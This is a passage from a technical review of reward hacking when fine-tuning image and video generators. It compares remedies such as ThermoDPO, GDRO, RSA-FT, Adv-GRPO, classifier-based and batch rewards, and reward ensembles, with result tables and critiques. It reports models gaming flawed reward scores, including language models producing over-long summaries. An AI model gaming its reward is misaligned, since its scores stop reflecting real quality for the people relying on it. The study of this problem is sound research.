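Here $D_\theta F$ converts a change in the weights into a change in the picture, and $\Pi_N$ keeps only the part of that change perpendicular to the surface. If the condition holds, every sufficiently small training step moves the picture off the surface. Han and colleagues call this manifold drift.

The condition applies to any loss, but it does not show that FlowDPO always meets it or how far its pictures move off the surface. The surface is also an idealization, because a smooth flow spreads Gaussian noise over the whole space, so the original model gives every picture some tiny probability. The argument works only if the surface stands for the region that contains nearly all of the model's output. Even then, leaving that region is not always harmful, and Han and colleagues accept that a weak model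 may benefit from it.

Their remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term that keeps the model accurate on the preferred image. They call the version used in the experiments ThermoDPO-weighted:

$$\tau\log\left(1 + e^{(e_w - e_l)/\tau} + e^{(1-t)^2\,\ell_w/\tau}\right)$$

The new term contains $\ell_w$, the model's full squared error on the preferred image, so the loss now penalizes making both predictions worse. The factor $(1-t)^2$ gives this term the most weight near the finished image. The temperature $\tau$ controls how the terms combine. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the loss is the largest of 0, $e_w - e_l$ and $(1-t)^2\ell_w$. If the last is largest, training amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images.

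Han and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem, a curved surface in three dimensions with two preferred bumps and a dip to avoid. They knew the formula for the surface, so they could count how many of 10,000 generated points lay within 0.15 of the surface.

| Method | In the preferred regions | On the surface | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 1$ | 92.0% | 0% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 100$ | 43.4% | 88.2% | 37.7% |
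| FlowDPO, $\beta = 1$, with KL penalty | 51.7% | 87.4% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred points only | 93.6% | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 92.7% | 92.2% | 87.6% |

FlowDPO with $\beta = 1$ clearly drifted. Nearly all its points had the right horizontal position, but none were on the surface. ThermoDPO-weighted did best, but fine-tuning on the preferred points alone came close, so the rejected points added little here.

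Rejected images mattered more on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which Han and colleagues trained on pairs for text rendering. These are the results at a guidance scale of 4.5:

| Method | Text score | GenEval | HPSv3 | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 0.63 | 8.68 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 9.59 | 3.19 |
| FlowDPO | 0.70 | 0.46 | 6.83 | 2.89 |
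| FlowDPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.62 | 8.58 | 3.09 |
| ThermoDPO-weighted | 0.87 | 0.65 | 9.46 | 3.16 |

Plain FlowDPO lowered all three held-out scores, while ThermoDPO-weighted raised them. Han and colleagues report that ThermoDPO-weighted had an average gain of 16.0% over the four scores, the largest of the methods they compared. But most of that average comes from a 47.5% gain in the text score, which the training pairs targeted. Fine-tuning on preferred images did better than ThermoDPO-weighted on the held-out scores. A KL penalty led to the highest text score, with little loss on the others. At a guidance scale of 2, ThermoDPO-weighted had a smaller average gain than fine-tuning on preferred images.

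In a human comparison on 30 prompts, ThermoDPO-weighted generally won on visual quality and was competitive on text accuracy. The remedy therefore works, but not clearly better than simpler ones. The real-image experiment also cannot directly confirm the diagnosis. Nobody has a formula for the surface of plausible pictures, so a fall in held-out scores could come from drift or from a shift toward worse pictures that the original model already made.

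### Learning from stored groups

GDRO, whose user study on text rewards was described earlier, had the same weakness. Wang, Chen and colleagues designed it to avoid generating new images throughout training. They generate 16 images per prompt in advance, score them once and train on groups of six.

For each group of images, the actual rewards $r_i$ become target probabilities proportional to $e^{r_i/\tau}$, with temperature $\tau = 0.05$. The model's probabilities come from how much better it predicts each image's velocity than the original model does. Training moves these probabilities toward the targets, then removes the top image and repeats the process for the rest. With two images and a temperature near zero, the method reduces to ordinary preference optimization.

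These targets reflect the size of reward differences, which group normalization discards. Rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5 become targets of 88%, 12% and almost 0%, while the nearly tied rewards 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98 become 40%, 33% and 27%.

But the loss again depends only on relative accuracy. Wang, Chen and colleagues noticed that the model's predictions worsened even for the best image in each group, though more slowly than for the worst, and that picture quality suffered. So they added the ordinary velocity error on the best image to the loss, much as ThermoDPO does for the preferred image.

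GDRO reached a text score of 0.87 in 30 GPU-hours, while Flow-GRPO took 60. It reached a GenEval score of 0.85 in 68 hours, while Flow-GRPO took 250. GDRO also kept more of the original style at the same scores. On the text prompts, UnifiedReward's style rating fell from 3.26 to 3.24 with GDRO and to 3.18 with Flow-GRPO. On GenEval, it fell from 3.24 to 3.16 with GDRO and to 3.11 with Flow-GRPO.

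GDRO's settings do not transfer well between rewards. A looser constraint led to hacking on text rendering but worked better on GenEval, perhaps because moving objects or changing their number requires larger changes to the picture than correcting letters. Wang, Chen and colleagues also concede that GDRO does not prevent all hacking. Their corrected score, which combines the training score with UnifiedReward's ratings, stopped rising steadily for GDRO too.

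### Learning too much from the first rounds

Based on experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Zhang and colleagues in 2024 attributed overoptimization partly to giving every denoising step the same final reward and partly to primacy bias. Primacy bias is the tendency of reinforcement learning systems to overfit to their earliest experience.

TDPO trains a small network, called a critic, to predict the final reward from the unfinished picture at each denoising step. The step's own reward is the actual final reward minus this prediction. If the critic predicts an aesthetic score of 6.0 from a half-finished picture and the final score is 6.5, the step's reward is 0.5. TDPO updates the generator after every denoising step, 100 times per round, while the standard version of DDPO updates it twice.

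In theory, subtracting a critic's prediction from the reward makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, as long as the prediction depends only on the current state. The critic could therefore make training steadier, but it would not fix a flawed reward.

To study primacy bias, Zhang and colleagues sorted the critic's neurons into active ones and dormant ones, which never responded to any input. Resetting only the active neurons every ten rounds reduced overoptimization, and TDPO-R adds this reset to TDPO. Resetting all the neurons made overoptimization worse, and resetting only the dormant ones made it worse still. Earlier work on reinforcement learning had recommended resetting dormant neurons to restore a network's ability to learn.

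Zhang and colleagues suggest that the dormant neurons limit overfitting and that the active ones store the bias. The results rule out the simpler idea that resetting any part of the critic helps, but they do not show what the dormant neurons do. Resetting the generator's active neurons destroyed what it had learned.

They also compared TDPO-R with TDPO plus a KL penalty, using the LAION predictor as the reward and ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore as held-out evaluators. At the same aesthetic score, TDPO-R scored higher on the held-out evaluators. This is best read as a historical result, because it consists of curves for one old generator, with no human ratings, and the published settings omit the penalty's weight. A poorly chosen weight would make the penalty look weak, and Jena and colleagues needed weights 100 times apart for two similar generators.

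Neuron resets cannot be applied directly to Flow-GRPO because it has no critic. Separate rewards for each denoising step are still used, however. According to the survey by Liu, He and Li, DenseGRPO predicts a finished picture at every step and rewards the step for the change in that picture's score. It reached a PickScore of 23.1, compared with 22.5 for Flow-GRPO. The higher score is evidence of better optimization, but not necessarily of less hacking.

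### Rival causes or stages of one failure

Most of these faults occur at different points in one round of training. Normalization turns scores into advantages, clipping limits how far each advantage moves the weights, and drift is the resulting change in the pictures the model produces. The reward model then scores those pictures, and it may be less accurate on them because they differ from its training examples. Normalization could therefore magnify a small bias in the scores, faulty clipping could let that bias move the weights too far, and the reward model could score the new pictures with a larger bias.

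On this view, the diagnoses are compatible, but none of the faults they identify can be the root cause of reward hacking in general. Reward backpropagation uses neither group normalization nor probability ratios, yet Clark and colleagues' models still collapsed into producing near-copies of one picture. The clock with "4:45" written on its face came from a search that left the generator's weights unchanged, so no update rule was at fault. Such exploits require only a flawed reward and some way of selecting high-scoring images.

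The corrections can also conflict. VGPO, another method in the survey by Liu, He and Li, adds a term to the normalization so that advantages do not vanish when all the images in a group get similar scores. Wang, Li and colleagues worry instead that such groups get too much weight. Both could be right for different rewards. A small difference in score is more likely to reflect a real difference between the images when a text reader finds one wrong letter than when UnifiedReward gives 3.02 instead of 3.01.

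Without a KL penalty, a method with corrected clipping or an added critic still optimizes the average reward, so Jena and colleagues' argument about collapse applies to it. Optimizing win rates leads to a similar result, because a picture that beats all others keeps gaining probability until the model makes little else. A better update rule can delay exploits or let the model learn real improvements first. The extra terms in ThermoDPO and GDRO, however, tie the model to particular good images, so they work more like the data-based penalty in DDRL.

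The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* tests whether a better update rule and a KL penalty work well together, using runs on the text reward with and without a penalty of weight 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably. With the penalty in place, GRPO-Guard still reached higher held-out scores than Flow-GRPO, so the corrected clipping gave a benefit that the penalty did not. Wang, Liang and colleagues accept that the clipping cannot remove hacking caused by the reward model's own flaws. They suggest larger reward models for that problem, but these would slow training because GRPO must score many images.

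## Reward models that are harder to exploit

A larger reward model may make fewer mistakes on ordinary images, but training still pushes the generator toward images that the reward model scores incorrectly. Several groups have tried other remedies, such as smoothing the reward's gradient, retraining the reward model during fine-tuning, or scoring whole batches of images. Each makes some exploits harder but also changes what the generator is rewarded for.

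### Score gains that nobody can see

A change too small for a person to notice can flip an image classifier's answer, and researchers call an image altered in this way an adversarial example. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that reward models share this weakness and that reward hacking resembles an adversarial attack.

For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the new score is approximately

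$$r(x+\delta) \approx r(x) + \nabla r(x)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla r(x)$ has one entry for each pixel value, and a 512 by 512 colour picture has 786,432 pixel values. If these values run from 0 to 1 and each gradient entry has a size of 0.001, moving every value by 0.002 in the direction that raises the score increases it by $786{,}432 \times 0.001 \times 0.002 \approx 1.6$. Each value changes by only about half of one brightness level on an ordinary screen.

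Preference training doesn't rule out such gradients. Human votes constrain the score only on the pictures that people compared, and no two of those pictures differed only by this faint pattern, so the pattern's effect on the score is accidental.

A generator uses the same weights for every image, so reward backpropagation finds changes that raise the score across many prompts. The generator cannot easily add a separate invisible pattern to each image. Over many updates, the shared changes can grow into visible textures.

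### Whether direct gradients make hacking easier

Policy-gradient training uses only the scores of finished pictures. In the simplest case, where the algorithm adds Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of scale $\sigma$ to a picture and scores the result, the gradient that it estimates is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big] = \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

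The right-hand side is the gradient of the score averaged over noisy copies of the picture. Averaging flattens any peak much narrower than the noise, so an exploit that depends on an exact pattern of pixels mostly disappears. Real training has many denoising steps, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that reward backpropagation will lead to more hacking. The argument does not cover broad errors, because if the score rises steadily as pictures become more painterly, the averaged score does too.

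Reward backpropagation can fail quickly. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator on a reward model that scores the unfinished, compressed video directly, and passed the gradient through a single denoising step. Without any other constraint, the videos blurred by step 15, showed grid-like artefacts by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. They partly blame the short gradient path, but their experiment has no policy-gradient run on the same reward for comparison.

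Policy-gradient training is also vulnerable to reward hacking. In the human evaluation in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Flow-GRPO lowered Stable Diffusion 3's image quality both with PickScore as the reward and with a text reward. The text reward has no usable gradient, so giant lettering cannot depend on having one. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train the image generator SiT on ImageReward until the score levelled off. The generator's pictures became less varied and developed strange rainbow patterns, similar to textures that might be blamed on adversarial gradients.

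Differences in training speed also make the methods hard to compare. DRaFT raises the aesthetic score far faster than DDPO, so it would start reward hacking sooner even if it did no more damage at a given score. Zhang and colleagues accounted for speed in their plots and found overoptimization in both DDPO and AlignProp. The hypothesis is plausible for narrow peaks in the score, but the evidence does not support it as a general rule.

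### Smoothing the gradient with RSA-FT

One could train a reward model to resist adversarial changes, but Kim and Sim consider this impractical because it would take a larger model and more labelled data. Their method, RSA-FT, leaves the reward model as it is and replaces the score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} r(x+\delta)$$

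Suppose picture A scores 0.9, but a tiny change can lower its score to 0.5. Picture B scores 0.8, and no tiny change can lower its score below 0.75. Ordinary training favors A, while RSA-FT favors B.

Finding the exact minimum would require a search, so each training step uses an approximation:

1. The generator makes an image, and the reward model scores it.
2. The algorithm computes the gradient of the score with respect to the image. It then prepares a change $\delta$ of length $\rho$ in the opposite direction, which lowers the score.
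3. It does the same for the generator's weights, shifting them slightly in the direction that lowers the score.
4. The generator makes the image again with the shifted weights. The algorithm adds $\delta$, scores the result and computes a new gradient.
5. It applies this gradient to the original weights and discards both changes.

The reward model's own weights stay fixed throughout. For the image part, a first-order calculation shows what the procedure does:

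$$\nabla r(x+\delta) \approx \nabla\big[\,r(x) - \rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert\,\big]$$

The generator still gains from a higher score but pays a penalty where the score is steep.

To check that steepness matters, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 with DRaFT and measured how far the perturbation in step 2 lowered the score. This drop correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. But the measurements come from successive points in training, so anything that grew as quality fell would show a similar correlation.

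They then added RSA-FT to four reward-backpropagation methods. One of these, DRTune, computes gradients at only a tenth of the denoising steps. All runs used HPSv2 as the reward. Each arrow goes from the score with ordinary training to the score with RSA-FT, both measured on DrawBench prompts.

| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None (original) | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
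| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRaFT, last step | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignProp | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRTune | 30.63 → 31.16 | 21.34 → 21.52 | 0.477 → 0.540 |
| SDXL | None (original) | 27.41 | 22.31 | 0.619 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 29.45 → 30.31 | 22.41 → 22.60 | 0.705 → 0.719 |
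| SDXL | DRTune | 30.04 → 31.58 | 22.49 → 22.61 | 0.804 → 0.944 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None (original) | 28.77 | 22.45 | 0.914 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | ReFL | 29.45 → 29.81 | 22.38 → 22.51 | 0.921 → 0.953 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DRTune | 29.48 → 29.89 | 22.41 → 22.61 | 0.914 → 0.979 |

Ordinary training lowered PickScore slightly below the original model's level in four of the eight runs, while RSA-FT raised it above that level in all eight. The gains on FLUX.1-dev were similar but smaller.

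But RSA-FT also raised the training score every time. If it worked only by blocking exploits, one might expect that score to fall or stay level. RSA-FT may instead be a better optimizer, which could also explain the higher held-out scores. The largest gain came with AlignProp, whose ordinary run had barely improved on the original model. Plotting the held-out scores against HPSv2 throughout each run would help separate the two explanations.

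Other results are mixed. With DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a second set of prompts, either perturbation alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, while using both left it nearly unchanged at 21.92. RSA-FT kept the ReFL model's pictures closer to the original model's (an FID of 49 instead of 76) but moved the DRTune model's slightly further away (93 instead of 89). Seventeen people who compared pictures generally preferred those from RSA-FT, but Kim and Sim treat this only as supporting evidence.

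RSA-FT needs a second generation and a second gradient computation for each update, which should roughly double the computation needed for training. Its protection also seems narrow, because the best value of $\rho$ was only 0.01. If this is the length of the whole change, as the formula implies, each pixel value in a 512×512 picture moves by only about 0.00001. Such a change doesn't alter a picture's style or add a missing object, so the generator can still exploit any bias that holds across a wide range of similar pictures. Kim and Sim leave the use of RSA-FT with policy gradients to future work.

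### Retraining the reward against reference images

Even a smooth reward can become outdated as the generator changes. In a second run, Su, Han and colleagues kept the reward model frozen and trained the video generator against it while also continuing the generator's ordinary training on real videos. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28. Halfway through, the reward model already scored generated videos well above real ones, at 0.75 against 0.55. The generator had moved to a kind of video that the reward model had not been trained to score.

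One response is to keep training the reward model on the generator's latest output. *AdaNAT* (2024) did this for token-based image generation, on the hypothesis that a changing reward is harder to overfit. *The Image as Its Own Reward* applies the idea to text-to-image models with a method called Adv-GRPO.

Adv-GRPO starts from PickScore and eight reference images per prompt from a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. PickScore gives many of these references low scores despite their quality. Whenever the generator's images score higher on average than the references, the algorithm treats this as a sign of possible hacking. It then retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references higher and the generated images lower. Between these corrections, the generator trains with the usual group-relative advantages.

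A second version replaces PickScore with DINOv2, a network that learned general image features without labels. DINOv2 stays frozen, and only a small classifier on top of it learns to separate reference images from generated ones, using both the whole image and random patches. The classifier gets ten updates for every generator update.

Twelve experts compared pictures from versions of Stable Diffusion 3 trained in different ways, with 100 prompts per setting. The table gives the main published win rates for Adv-GRPO.

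| Reward in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Criterion | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore, retrained | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 70.0% |
| Text accuracy plus similarity to references | Flow-GRPO on text accuracy | Aesthetics | 85.3% |
| PickScore, retrained | Original model | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| DINOv2 classifier, retrained | Original model | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINOv2 classifier, retrained | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Quality | 93.5% |

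Adv-GRPO achieved the first two results without giving up much of the training score. Its PickScore was 22.78, against 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, and both methods scored 0.91 on text.

The 85.3% is not evidence for retraining, though, because Adv-GRPO cannot adjust the text reader's output. For text, it only adds a reward for similarity to a reference image, measured with CLIP. Giant lettering on an empty background would presumably lower that similarity.

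The main comparison also seems to use Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty. A separate run with a penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84 and a text score of 0.80, and the paper concludes that such penalties are fragile. In Liu and colleagues' work on a closely related generator, a well-tuned penalty lowered PickScore by only about 0.1 points, so the penalty in the separate run was probably too strong.

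Retraining reduced the bias in PickScore but did not remove it. The generator trained on the retrained PickScore produced more attractive pictures than the original model, but with somewhat lower image quality. The DINOv2 version improved aesthetics, quality and prompt match, but its text score rose only from 0.59 to 0.69, far below the 0.91 reached with a dedicated text reward.

Adv-GRPO needs reference images and extra updates to the reward model. It also rewards the generator for resembling Qwen-Image's pictures, including any faults in them. In another experiment, anime references turned the generator's output into anime. This is useful for a developer who wants that style, but it shows how strongly the references determine the result.

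Retraining the reward model can also fail. When Su, Han and colleagues retrained their video reward without further constraints, the motion score first rose to between 84 and 90, then fell below 20. A classifier trained only to separate real videos from generated ones can rely on trivial artefacts, so fooling it doesn't necessarily make a video better. Their full method, CoRe, therefore also trains the reward model to score good real videos above poor real ones. It keeps the generator's features close to those of real videos and stops increasing a generated video's reward once it matches that of its real counterpart. With CoRe, the motion score stayed above the original model's, although image quality was a few points lower. The whole run took about eight GPU-hours.

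### Real data as the target

Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, treat resemblance to real images as the goal. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, the best output distribution is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)}$. For this to equal the distribution of real images, $q(x)$, the reward has to be

$$r(x) = \log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

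A classifier trained to distinguish real images from the original model's can estimate this ratio. The ideal classifier gives an image the probability $D(x) = q(x)/(q(x)+p_{\text{ref}}(x))$ of being real, so $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ equals the reward above. If well-formed spiders are four times as common in the real data as in the model's output, the ideal classifier gives a picture of one an 80% chance of being real, and the reward is $\log 4$. At the optimum, the fine-tuned model produces these pictures exactly four times as often as the original did, whereas a preference score has no built-in point at which the increase should stop.

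Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained the classifier once, on frozen DINOv2 features, and kept it fixed. They tested the method on four generators that produce images from an ImageNet object category rather than a written prompt. Without classifier-free guidance, SiT's FID fell from 9.38 to 2.62. ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score also rose for every generator, although none of them was a training reward.

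In the experiments, the best results came with a reward about ten times as strong as the theory prescribes. At that strength, the model collapsed unless the classifier's training included a small penalty on the steepness of its output, which fits Kim and Sim's account of steep gradients. At the theoretical strength, however, the same penalty made results worse. At forty times the theoretical strength, the model overfitted to the classifier's score.

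A classifier trained from scratch distinguished real from generated images with 95% accuracy, yet it was the worst reward tested, probably because it relied on artefacts that have little to do with how a picture looks. Accuracy in telling images apart therefore poorly predicts how well a reward will work in training.

The method takes little compute compared with pretraining, with 10,000 steps for the classifier and 3,000 for the generator. It trains the generator to match the data, so the generator also learns to produce dull photographs as often as they appear there. DINOv2's features also limit what the reward can correct. Preference training can follow as a second stage. When Beltran-Velez and colleagues then trained on ImageReward, models that had been through the first stage reached higher HPSv2 scores than those that had not, for the same drift in brightness and saturation.

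### Scoring a whole batch

Another way to protect variety is to base the reward on a measure of a whole set of images, such as the FID, where lower is better. If images had only one feature, the FID would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator that always makes the average image gets an FID of 1, while one with the right amount of variety but a mean that is off by 0.3 gets 0.09.

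As *AdaGen* (2026) notes, FID is awkward as a reward because it needs many images and can't score them individually. Li, Xu and colleagues get around this by keeping a set of 5,000 generated images. They replace 50 of these with new images of the same categories and recompute the FID of the whole set. Each of the 50 new images receives the negative of this FID as its reward, so training favors the groups of 50 that improved the set most. Every ten steps, the current generator makes a fresh set of 5,000.

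This lowered SiT's FID from 8.30 to 5.77, while the comparison run on ImageReward, which produced the rainbow patterns, raised it to 34.26. Li, Xu and colleagues also tested a second generator, EDM2, using the reward only to choose how to average eight saved checkpoints, and its FID fell from 3.74 to 3.52. Both are ImageNet generators, so the gains do not show that the method works for text-to-image models. The closest text-to-image evidence comes from Passaro and colleagues, who added a batch-level term to an ordinary reward and measured a modest gain in diversity.

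FID was both the training reward and the main measure, so a lower FID mostly shows that the optimization worked. A similar distance based on DINOv2 features also fell, from 230 to 165, which is better evidence that the images improved. The gains mostly did not carry over from the noisy sampler used in training to the deterministic one people normally use. Fifty images share one reward, so a malformed image in a good group still gets reinforced. The best SiT run took about 20 hours on 16 GPUs.

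The generator is now trained to match the reference images in one network's features. FID ignores prompts, so a text-to-image model trained on a batch score like this would need a separate reward for following the prompt.

### Reward models that understand or reason more

Many exploits succeed because the reward model does not recognize what is in the picture. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models an image and two captions in each test, only one of them correct. The captions differed in details such as the number or position of objects. Random guessing would be right half the time. The middle column shows how often each model predicted human choices between images.

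| Model | Human choices | Correct captions |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 61.6% | 63.8% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6% | 89.4% |

HPSv3 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on human preferences. The fine-tuning made the model better at predicting which image people prefer but much worse at recognizing what an image shows, even though the training data included over a million comparisons. Su, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the two images in a comparison usually differ in looks as well as content, so a model can predict most preferences from looks alone.

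Their remedy is to add training pairs that have the same image but different captions. If the score is the sum of a part for looks, $a(x)$, and a part for the match with the prompt, $m(x,c)$, the Bradley–Terry formula depends on

$$\big[a(x)+m(x,c_1)\big]-\big[a(x)+m(x,c_2)\big] = m(x,c_1)-m(x,c_2)$$

The image's appearance cancels out within each pair, so the model can reduce the loss only by judging how well the image matches the text. These pairs are easy to obtain because existing question-answering datasets supply them, and they made up about a quarter of the training mix. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model predicted human choices about as well as HPSv3 and recognized correct captions far more often. Generators trained with it as the reward for 50 iterations also scored higher on GenEval than those trained with other rewards.

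For one of the sample pictures, the prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, but the generator trained on HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on black. This is consistent with the drift to photorealism that Ban and colleagues saw. Su, Wang and colleagues report that HPSv3 tends toward photorealistic, conventionally attractive faces whatever the prompt.

A reward model that detects missing objects should be harder to exploit by leaving objects out. But 50 iterations are too few to show how well the new reward resists exploitation under long optimization. The "reasoning" in the paper's title refers to recognizing objects, positions and counts. The reward model outputs its score without first writing an analysis, so the experiments do not test whether writing one helps.

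In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter teacher model that reasons in writing before it scores. It agreed with human preferences on 89.6% of pairs in their own test set, compared with 81.4% for the same base model trained on scores without reasoning. The training methods also differed in other ways, so reasoning may account for only part of the gain. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the final score sometimes seems only loosely connected to the written reasoning.

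Reward models that reason before scoring are slow because they write about 750 tokens per score, or 18,000 for a group of 24 images. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a smaller student to reproduce the teacher's scores in a single token, with 88.6% agreement with people. They used the student to train an image generator for 10,000 iterations of reward backpropagation, with separate scores for prompt match, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. In comparisons on 400 new prompts, the trained generator's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 41.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that reward backpropagation can improve images over a long training run.

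This result is weaker evidence that reasoning prevents exploits, because the trained generator was compared with the generator before reward training, not with one trained on a reward without reasoning. The student also doesn't reason when it scores images. It learned to match the teacher on existing images, and its errors may be quite different from the teacher's on the new images that optimization produces. Rescoring the generator's images with the teacher at intervals during training would show whether the two models' scores start to diverge.

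## Combining rewards and penalizing known exploits

A picture that exploits one reward often scores badly on another. Giant lettering, for example, raises the text score but tends to lower preference scores. Many developers therefore train on several rewards at once, and some add a reward or a rule to discourage a particular exploit. Both approaches can work, but the results depend heavily on how the developer combines the scores.

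### Why a simple sum falls short

As with held-out evaluators, each of $n$ reward models gives a picture its true quality $q$ plus a shared error $e$ and an error $u_i$ of its own. The average score is

$$\bar s = q + e + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

If the models' own errors are independent, averaging cancels more of them as $n$ grows, but it does not reduce the shared error $e$. For example, if both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 0.1, the total error has a standard deviation of 0.14 for a single reward model and 0.11 for an average of five, and adding more models cannot bring the total below 0.10.

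*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with unbiased reward models, the true quality of the trained model approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between reward models can't reveal an error they all make. GARDO, which penalizes images that one reward model ranks much higher than two others do, would therefore miss such an error.

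The best experimental evidence comes from language models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a network that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest score to different answers out of 16 more than half the time. Averaging models from different pretraining runs reduced reward hacking more than averaging models from the same run, but neither eliminated it. Summaries still became too long when the reward was general quality and too short when it was factual accuracy, because all the reward models made similar mistakes.

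Image rewards often have this problem. HPSv2 and PickScore share a CLIP base, so combining them is closer to combining models from a single pretraining run. HPSv2, Grounding DINO and ORM all did little better than chance on Hong and colleagues' distorted images, so their sum is unlikely to penalize distortions reliably.

Another problem is that a reward with a larger scale can dominate the sum. Suppose picture A scores 1.0 with a detector and 0.27 with HPSv2, while picture B scores 0.4 and 0.30. B's HPSv2 lead of 0.03 is almost four times the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, but A still has the higher total, 1.27 to 0.70, because the detector scores differ by 0.6. *APEX* (2026) combines a high-variance text reward with PickScore, DeQA and an aesthetic score, and lists "variance hijacking" and conflicting gradients among the problems it tries to solve.

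Group normalization does not help if it is applied after the rewards are summed. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider two outputs and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one output earns 0 in total, the advantages are the same whether the other earns 1 or 2. Normalizing each reward separately and then adding the results makes the advantages twice as large when the other output earns 2 as when it earns 1. This worked better than the usual method for training language models on tool use, mathematics and coding. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) also computes a separate advantage for each reward when training text-to-image models.

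Weights are also a weak way to set priorities among rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to raise than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. It can work better to count the easy reward only if the harder one has passed a threshold.

Some rewards also conflict. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on CLIP's text-image similarity alone. After 400 steps, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, but HPS fell by 2.8% and another preference reward fell by 4.4%.

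Combining several rewards can do worse than using one. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev with the recipe released alongside DiffusionNFT, which sums PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity in all five stages and adds a GenEval reward in one stage and a text reward in another. The resulting model won 29.0% of comparisons with the original model when Gemini 3.5 Flash was the judge, and 39.6% when GPT-5.4 was. A model trained on PickScore alone won 46.1% and 51.7%, respectively. The comparison is not clean, because two of the stages also used different prompts, but it shows that summing rewards may give little protection against reward hacking.

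### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues blame reward hacking partly on the way most methods treat all prompts alike. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

where $R_k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights and $C$ a constant that stands for the highest possible total. But the highest score that an acceptable picture can reach differs between prompts. If the best plain grey wall scores 0.6 and the best sunset 0.9, pushing the wall toward 0.9 is likely to turn it into something other than a plain grey wall.

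The danger in the example is real, but the constant $C$ cannot be its cause. $C$ disappears from the gradient, so training is identical whether $C$ is 1 or 100. The problem is that the loss has no stopping point, so it would push scores past the ceiling even if every prompt had the same one. Jena and colleagues made a similar argument about maximizing any average reward.

Ba and colleagues' method, Pareto-guided optimal transport (PG-OT), provides a stopping point. Before training, the original model generates 50 pictures for each prompt, and every reward model scores them. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The pictures that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier, which becomes the target for that prompt.

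Training then has to decide which new picture should move toward which point on the frontier. Suppose the frontier for two rewards consists of A (0.9, 0.6) and B (0.7, 0.9), and the generator has just made C (0.6, 0.3) and D (0.3, 0.5). Optimal transport looks for the matching with the smallest total squared distance:

| Matching | Squared distances | Total |
|---|---|---|
| C to A, D to B | 0.18 + 0.32 | 0.50 |
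| C to B, D to A | 0.37 + 0.37 | 0.74 |

It therefore sends C mostly toward A and D mostly toward B, so each picture improves without having to reverse its strengths. The actual method can split a picture between several targets. Reward backpropagation reduces the loss, which is the total squared distance. The push weakens as a picture approaches its target, and pictures already on or beyond the frontier do not contribute to the loss.

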